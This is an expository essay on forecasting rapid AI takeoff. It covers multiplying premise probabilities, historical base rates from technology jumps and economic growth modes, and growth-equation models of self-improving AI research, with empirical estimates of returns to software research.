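A forecaster can split an argument into premises, give each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities together. The table does this for a six-step argument for rapid takeoff, using invented figures. The first column gives the forecaster's probability for each step considered on its own, and the second gives the probability for each step if all the earlier ones have happened.

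| Step | Considered alone | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do all AI research | 80% | 80% |
| Companies let it do so | 90% | 90% |
| Each improvement makes the next come sooner | 50% | 50% |
| Scarce chips don't hold it back | 60% | 80% |
| The speed-up lasts until AI is far beyond human ability | 50% | 75% |
| Nobody stops it | 80% | 80% |
| **All six** | **9%** | **17%** |

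Multiplying the probabilities helps correct for the conjunction fallacy, since six fairly likely steps may be unlikely to happen together. But only the second column gives the right answer, because it accounts for how the steps depend on each other. If improvements have been coming faster and faster, chips probably aren't holding research back much, and the speed-up is more likely to last. Ignoring these connections halves the result. Dependence can also lower the total. A frightening acceleration might prompt governments to step in, and if that cut the last figure in the second column from 80% to 40%, the total would be back at 9%.

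The statistician Nate Silver published a forecast of this kind in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who has survived the first four stages is clearly stronger than he seemed at the start, so he should have better than even odds at the fifth.

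Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out every other route to rapid takeoff. People working with AI might discover a far better training method before AI could do all the research, so rapid takeoff could happen even if the first step failed. If there were a 5% chance of rapid takeoff whenever the six-step route failed, a total of 9% would become about 13%. A sceptic can also lower the answer by dividing the argument into more steps. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for anything, and gives every step that figure, will get 53% from six steps but only 28% from twelve.

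### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument itself is a good one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper mainly about the safety of particle colliders. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

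The first term is the probability the argument gives, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the second term is rarely zero.

Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a 0.1% chance of rapid takeoff. We think the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and without it we would put the chance at 10%. The formula gives 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%, which is more than twenty times the sceptic's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. Now suppose a believer's argument gives a 95% chance but is only 40% likely to be sound. With the same 10% fallback, the result is 44%. The correction is largest for extreme figures. If an argument gave 9% and was 80% likely to be sound, the result would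 still be about 9%.

The chance that an argument is flawed is hard to estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg suggest considering separately whether the theory, the model built on it and the calculation are right. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction. In arguments about takeoff, the theory is the least certain part. If we gave the theory an 85% chance of being right, the model 95% and the calculation 99%, the argument would have about an 80% chance of being sound.

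The 10% in these examples is the probability of rapid takeoff if the argument turns out to be worthless, so further work on the argument cannot supply it. It has to come from other evidence, such as how often comparable changes have happened before.

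## Historical base rates and the choice of comparison class

The simplest way to get a starting probability is to collect past cases that resemble the new one and count how many turned out as the claim predicts. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a city's planned tram line will go over budget. Of 20 earlier tram lines, 14 did, so she starts at 70%. She then learns that the new line has a fixed-price contract. Eight of the earlier lines had one too, and four of those went over budget, which gives 50%. The narrower group is more relevant, but it contains only eight cases, so chance affects the result more.

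If none of the eight had gone over budget, the count would give 0%, which is almost certainly too low. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which raises the estimate to 10%.

Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so forecasters have mostly estimated base rates from sudden jumps in other technologies and past accelerations of the world economy.

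### Sudden jumps in technology

One well-known count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers collected suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead of their trends and looked for measures of progress with usable data. They ended up with 38 trends, including building height and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

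They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years' progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the new figure clearly departed from the earlier trend. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust.

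We can't use 32% as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they suspected of containing jumps. They call it an upper bound at best. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust on closer investigation, which gives 8%. Someone who replied to him thought this might still be too high.

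The base rate also depends on whether jumps are measured by how often they occur or by their share of total progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which implies a 2% chance over twenty years. But these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend.

Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps, and several of them involved a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI research might have a similar threshold if AI systems add little until they can work without human help.

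Other patterns make a jump in AI look less likely. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well the product worked. AI companies work directly on overall ability, which is closer to the second kind of measure. Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

The study is of limited use for judging takeoff because a rise can be very fast without counting as a jump. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring ten years' progress. On yearly data, that is a jump of only nine years, too small for even the study's lowest category. Similarly, around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the yearly rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164, but the study found no jump of more than ten years relative to the overall trend.

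A large jump can also happen without feedback. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

A sharp change in the rate of progress is a better comparison for takeoff. Grace counted at least one such change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, one coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. Because the trends were hand-picked, 15 in 38 is probably also too high.

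### Accelerations of the world economy

The economy offers fewer cases but a closer parallel to AI takeoff, because people use its output to make it grow. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as a series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate, and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
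|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

If the next mode were faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy would double in about one to two weeks.

This estimate looks more precise than it is. In Hanson's formula, 6.3 years is the doubling time that the industrial economy is approaching, but the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. A simpler formula fitted the same history almost as well but put the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

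The method is even less reliable for predicting timing. If the industrial period had contained as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming period, the next growth mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. The model also includes random shocks, so growth could have been faster or slower than it was. When the model is projected forward, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>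 that this never happens.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. He uses it to challenge the usual forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. The tiny probability of no explosion assumes that the model is right, and similar models have failed before. The 1960 forecast of an infinite population by 2026 used the same kind of curve and failed when population growth slowed.

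Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the model's simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. The run of high results suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, and the run of low results suggests that growth is no longer accelerating in the way the model requires.

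The early population data are also very weak. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced one influential set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Small errors in such data can make a slowdown in growth look like an acceleration. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which is close to the standard estimates. Growth then rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterward. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 1.5 times as large, growth falls from 0.042% to 0.034%.

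Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Paul Christiano agreed that the early data seem too poor to use, but replied that discarding them removes evidence for both views. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because it is simpler than a series of separate periods and fits the better data since 1500.

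Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, pointed out that growth in separate bursts could also lead to an explosion if each burst were faster and came sooner than the last. The bursts in Hanson's series meet that condition, but a single burst gives no pattern to extend. If Garfinkel is right, history shows that the growth rate can rise a great deal but gives very little evidence about when it might do so again.

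### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such comparisons are any use for AI. In their 2008 debate, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

Hanson doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind, but he thought fast growth in general was plausible. He gave his series of growth modes a 50–75% chance of continuing roughly as before, which would mean an economy with a doubling time of between a week and a month.

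Hanson used abstractions, which are descriptions that keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. The features to keep depend on the question, so we need a hammer's length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it hits, but we need to know who owns it to predict who will be holding it. He argued that we should judge an abstraction by how well it has worked on other cases, and he took his from the economics of growth, where researchers had tested them for decades. In a later post, *Test Near, Apply Far*, he advised against inventing abstractions that apply only to remote events.

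One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned for his team to build tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was well placed to pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, if any small group could. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

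Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they know exactly how each part behaves. For something like a kitchen renovation, the best guide is how similar projects went, because there are many of them and people tend to be too optimistic. But he thought past cases stop being a reliable guide when the underlying causes change. The best we can do then is to reason about the new causes and draw only rough conclusions. He called this method the "weak inside view".

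His example was Moore's law, which depends on human engineers. If minds that ran a million times faster did the engineering, he expected chips to improve faster, though he couldn't say by how much. The past rate would be a poor guide because it came from people who all thought at about the same speed.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky argued that choosing a comparison class requires a theory of causes. Anyone who groups farming, industry and self-improving AI together has nearly reached a conclusion about AI before looking at any numbers. He saw the origin of life as the only event comparable to self-improving AI, and even then only in size.

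Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's class is strong. The class has very few members, and Hanson chose them because growth sped up. It can suggest how large an acceleration might be, but not how often a promising new technology causes one. To learn that, we would also have to count cases like Engelbart's.

The weak inside view has a different problem, which is that it has hardly any track record. Yudkowsky himself found it hard to think of a past case in which the two methods had clashed. Rutherford's and Szilard's opposite judgements of atomic energy may be such a case, but Szilard is famous because he was right, so we can't infer from his success how often such reasoning works.

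The terms "inside view" and "outside view" have since become vague. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in 2021 that people were using "outside view", which originally meant forecasting from a reference class, to also mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias or distrusting anything that sounds strange. He found that people had called the same model of AI timelines both an inside view and an outside view. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't automatically apply to these other practices, so he recommended naming the specific method instead.

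### One claim, three probabilities

Even forecasters who agree to use reference classes can get very different answers. For example, the table gives three ways of using the record above to estimate the probability that the growth rate of the world economy will rise sharply, and stay high, by 2046.

| Comparison | Calculation | Probability by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions per year | Two in 10,000 years (farming and industry) | 0.4% |
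| Growth transitions per doubling of output | Two in about 26 doublings, with about one more doubling by 2046 | 8% |
| Roodman's accelerating curve | Median explosion date of 2047 | About 50% |

The first two rows use the same two events but differ twentyfold because their units differ. The claim is also only about the economy, and an AI could become far more capable than people without much affecting world output by 2046.

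The usual remedy is to use several classes and weight them. A forecaster who gives the first two rows 40% each and Roodman's curve 20% gets about 13%. Cutting the weight on his curve to 5% and splitting the rest equally lowers the estimate to about 6.5%. Averaging makes the disagreement easier to see, but the weights still need a justification. Past accuracy can't justify them yet because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasts of advanced AI can't yet be checked against outcomes.

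However, forecasters can ask whether the mechanism behind each class still operates. Counting transitions per year assumes that a transition was as likely in a Stone Age year as it is in a year now. Far more people now work on new ideas, which is a good reason to give the 0.4% little weight.

Roodman's curve depends on a loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further. The loop weakened when people began having fewer children as they got richer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. AI could restore the loop if companies could use revenue to buy chips and run AI researchers on them. The weight the curve deserves therefore depends on how well AI can do research, which has to be judged from the inside view.

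### Semi-informative priors

In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a method for cases in which the event has never happened. He called its results "semi-informative priors", because they use only a few basic facts about a field, such as when it began and how much effort people have put into it. His formula generalises Laplace's rule:

Chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

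Here n is the number of failed trials so far, and f is the chance of success that seemed reasonable before the first trial. Laplace's rule sets f to one half.

Davidson applied the formula to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies, absurdly, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year.

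Davidson instead chose f by looking at other cases, including ambitious technologies that serious researchers had tried to build. A value of 1 in 300 gives a probability of about 4% by 2036. The probability is higher if a trial is a fixed amount of research or computing, because both have grown quickly, so the coming years contain more trials. His central estimate was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out how capable AI had become, so these figures are only a starting point. Anyone forecasting AGI now has much better evidence.

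The method is less informative about takeoff, because a year counts as a trial only if an explosion could have happened in it. Seventy years of AI research without an intelligence explosion provide little evidence against one if AI could do little of the research in most of those years. With n close to zero, the formula returns roughly f, the forecaster's initial guess.

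## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

A forecaster needs an account of how the loop works to improve on an initial guess. Economists and AI researchers have written several such accounts as equations. Working through an equation shows which assumptions lead to an explosion and which matter most, but it can't show that the assumptions are true.

### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier theories had implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. In the form that people now use for AI, his equation is:

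dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for the quality of software.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. They sometimes duplicate each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.
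- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, then after technology doubles, the same researchers achieve a growth rate about 29% lower than before.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology improves. Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that steady growth therefore requires a growing number of researchers. If their number grows by n per cent a year, technology eventually grows by n × λ/β per cent a year.

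The returns parameter, r, is the ratio λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Fields differ greatly in β. Assuming λ is 1, Jones estimates that β is about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and about 3 for the whole US economy.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The number of researchers is then L = C × A, in suitable units. Putting this into the equation gives:

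dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Since δ and C don't change, the rate of improvement is a constant times A<sup>p</sup>, where p = 1 + λ − β is the growth exponent. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises over time and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

The exponent p and the ratio r = λ/β are both above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each time software doubles, the extra AI researchers speed up research by a factor of 2<sup>λ</sup>, while the growing difficulty slows it by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup>. So each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

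For example, suppose the first doubling takes three months and λ is 0.6. The table shows how many months it takes to complete 2, 10 and 20 doublings for three values of β.

| β | r | p | 2 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 22.4 | 33.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 60.5 | 302.6 |

Ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, take about 22 months if β is 0.5, 30 months if it is 0.6, and about 60 months if it is 0.8. With β at 0.5, each doubling is shorter than the last, and software would reach infinity after about 45 months. The second thousandfold improvement takes about twenty years if β is 0.8.

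So a fairly small change in one uncertain number determines whether there is an explosion. It would also be hard to tell early on which case we were in, because all three cases are within a month of each other after two doublings.

For the first few years, how far r is from 1 matters more than which side of the threshold it falls on. If β is 0.59, software goes to infinity, but only after 36 years, and if β is 0.61, it never does. Ten doublings take 29 months in the first case and 31 in the second.

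Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Under the definitions used here, this could well be a rapid takeoff, though it is not an intelligence explosion.

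### Partial automation and wider loops

The calculation above assumes that AI does all the research and that nobody adds chips. Jones also considers an economy in which machines do only a share of research tasks but people can keep building more machines. In his model, growth explodes once that share reaches β. If β is two-thirds, machines need to do only two-thirds of the tasks.

Jones questions this result because computers, laboratory instruments and the internet have been automating parts of research for a century, and US growth hasn't accelerated. Growth might have slowed without them, but he thinks the model is at least incomplete. He also points out that there may be a best possible idea, in which case technology would reach a maximum instead of going to infinity.

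*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one makes the others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software loop too weak to cause explosive growth with fixed chips could therefore do so with better chips and more money. In the paper's simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

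### Infinity and generation time

All these models assume that the rate of improvement depends on a power of A. Economists chose that form largely because it is convenient, and Ord asks what happens without it. He replaces A<sup>p</sup> with any function f(A). The time needed to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

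t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A<sub>0</sub> to ∞

If this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote at time t*. If f(A) is A<sup>2</sup> and A starts at 10, the integral is 1/10, so A reaches infinity after a tenth of a unit of time. If f(A) is A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite, so A remains finite at all times.

When f(A) is a power of A, every curve that outgrows all exponentials also has an asymptote. Ord shows that this need not hold for other functions, and his main example is f(A) = A log A. Exponential growth might take A from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in equal periods. Under A log A, A is squared in each period, so it goes from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million. This eventually outgrows every exponential, but A is still finite on every date.

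Growth of this kind could occur if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each one became slightly more productive as their number rose, because they could use each other's results. Ord thinks this is plausible but would matter little if improvement were continuous, since a small amount of duplicated work would prevent such growth.

But improvement happens in steps, because an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. The time this takes is the generation time, and it sets the pace of improvement as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose A starts at 10 and each generation adds A<sup>2</sup>. It rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. From the same starting point, the continuous equation reaches infinity after a tenth of a generation, before the first successor exists.

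A vertical asymptote is impossible if the generation time is fixed, or if it shrinks but never drops below some positive minimum. Only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

A can reach infinity by a finite date only if generations shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If each takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's extreme case, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and A would go to infinity even if each added only one point. If they instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and A stays finite at every date, however much each generation adds.

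Ord expects a floor on generation times because every kind of feedback loop seems to need some minimum time. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that organises its work, but this affects only a small part of its ability, so the gains would probably soon run out unless the model itself improved.

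Suppose each generation improves AI by 10%. The first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. AI would improve by about 21% a year at the start. Generations would reach the one-month minimum after about fifty months, and AI would then become slightly more than three times as good every year. Growth would be faster than exponential before the minimum was reached, and exponential afterwards until it approached some other limit.

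So Ord's argument rules out a literal infinity but not a dangerous acceleration. In the A<sup>2</sup> example, A rose about 15-million-fold in three generations.

Ord's argument affects how people should interpret data. If AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard equation would calculate a date on which it becomes infinite. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, AI's ability would never become infinite. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would help show how much faster the loop could still become. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

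### How many researchers can work at once

The standard equation also uses the same λ however many researchers there are. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. They would finish a year's research in just over two hours, which is impossible if some of the experiments take weeks.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes in parallel, might let more people work at once. Trammell, the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, calls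 such tools parallelisation technology.

In his model, the outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

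As a result, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion in Trammell's model with a fixed supply of chips, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AIs can start with identical knowledge and share all their results, so many more AIs than humans may be able to work together on research. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit on how many can work together could keep rising.

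### Efficiency and intelligence

When A measures efficiency, software that is a thousand times better lets a company run a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher, each no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. But this does not model the intelligence explosion itself.

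Modelling intelligence directly would require a numerical scale for it, and the shape of the curve would depend on the scale chosen, as it does with chess ratings. Whether the curve has a vertical asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without limit as some date approaches, so does its logarithm.

An infinite score on a measure of AI ability needn't mean infinite intelligence. Suppose we measure an AI by how many tasks it completes, on average, for each one it gets wrong. It scores 9 if it succeeds 90% of the time, 99 if it succeeds 99% of the time, and infinity if it never fails. Ord points out that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be worse than people at learning or original work.

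Unlimited efficiency might have the same weakness, because extra computing power might not help much with problems whose answers a computer can't check.

### A simulation of the first year

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn the standard model into probabilities. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with thirty equally capable AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast, while its stock of chips stays fixed. Research needs both thinking and experiments, so extra AI researchers help less than they do in the simpler equation. Data are needed to determine how much the shortage of experiments would slow research in practice.

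The simulation runs many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Small surveys, a simple model and judgement |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | One measured value, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress | 11 years | Largely guesswork |
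| Gain from more AI researchers working at once | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Assumption |

Even r, the input with the best data, involves a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden started with 1.4, an estimate for image recognition. They raised it to about 4 to allow for improvements in ability, then lowered it to 1.2, partly because the number of chips would be fixed and ideas would get harder to find. Their methods mostly gave figures between 10 and 28 for the initial speed-up, but they chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

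They estimated the distance to the limits of software by comparing AI with the human brain and then guessing how much better than the brain a learning system could be. For example, they guessed that better learning algorithms might make it 3 to 30 times better. Multiplying such factors gave a possible improvement of up to fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the brain. They thought this seemed extremely high, so they reduced it to ten orders of magnitude.

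They also assumed that r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 only a sixth of the way to that limit. With all four inputs at their medians, the feedback loop therefore raises the speed of progress by at most about a third above its initial eightfold level before progress starts to slow.

The simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years' worth. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 41% and 12%.

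These results are very close to what Davidson and Houlden assumed about the initial speed-up. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra computing power. With fixed chips, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. In their assumed range, the chance of an initial speed-up of more than six times is about 60%, and the chance of one of more than twenty times is about 17%.

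The match is partly a coincidence, because feedback increases the speed in some runs and reduces it in others. But it means that anyone who doubts the initial speed-up should also doubt the results. If the range for the initial speed-up were 1 to 16 times, with a median of 4, the chance of starting more than six times as fast would fall from 60% to 35%.

Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model made almost no difference. Letting AI's contribution build up gradually over five years raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. They attribute this increase to that version's more favourable values for r and for the distance to the limits.

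They have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their model assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility that AI discovers a radically better approach or that current methods stop working soon after research becomes fully automated. They therefore think it underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. They are more confident in the broad conclusion that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and could possibly be more than ten times as fast. They think a thirtyfold speedup would require software to improve by thirty orders of magnitude or AI to undergo a major paradigm shift.

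## Estimates of the feedback loop from data

Davidson and Houlden started from an r of 1.4, one of only a handful of measured values. Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research because r describes how software responds to research effort, whoever supplies it. They have to assume that software would respond the same way once AI did the work.

### How researchers estimate r

In the growth equation, software improves at a constant percentage rate when growth in research effort exactly makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case:

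r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose the computing needed to train an image recogniser to a given accuracy halves every 9 months, while research effort doubles every 12.6 months. In 63 months, efficiency doubles seven times and effort doubles five times, so r is 7/5, or 1.4.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought, give a rougher estimate for computer algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large datasets became 28% more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4. They advise treating this estimate with great caution. One reason for caution is that most programmers don't work on improving algorithms.

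Epoch AI has fitted the equation more carefully in five fields, usually with the number of researchers or papers as the measure of effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

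Language models matter most for takeoff. In a November 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for them in two ways. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimate was above 1 and higher than for image recognition or reinforcement learning.

Their other method used OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field grew about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight in research effort, because it made up roughly that share of research spending. Effort therefore grew at a rate of about 1.15. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of effort gives an r of 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

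One method puts r above the threshold and the other just below it. The second result is also very sensitive to the efficiency figure. Epoch had earlier estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Using the ends of that interval in the same calculation gives r values of about 1.4 and 0.5.

### Adjustments by judgement

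Eth and Davidson think the measured values understate r for AI. They guess that r might double if the estimate counted, in addition to better training methods, improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools, and techniques that make a model run faster. Counting new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4.

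They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 because the measurements come from years when researchers had growing computing power for experiments, not a fixed number of chips.

The upward adjustments could multiply r by four, whereas the top of the measured range for image recognition is three times the bottom. So the final range depends at least as much on judgement as on data. It is also too wide to be much use for predicting takeoff. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. Ten doublings would take just over three months if r stayed at 2, and 85 years if it stayed at 0.5.

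An r above 1 wouldn't be extraordinary. Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though he may have overestimated both. But few technologies have improved as fast as chips, and Jones puts β at 3 for the whole US economy, which implies an r of only a third.

### Problems with the data

Ho and Whitfill think the existing estimates, including their own, can't settle the question. The ranges include values above and below 1, and the measures of both effort and efficiency are poor.

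Counting papers about language leaves out useful research in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and this idea owes much to computer vision research. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. But many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models, in which case leaving them out matters less.

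The measure of efficiency for language models is a single average growth rate over several years. Using it requires assuming that progress was steady, but Ho and Whitfill think the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up. Chess is easier to study because the ratings of chess programs give a value for every year.

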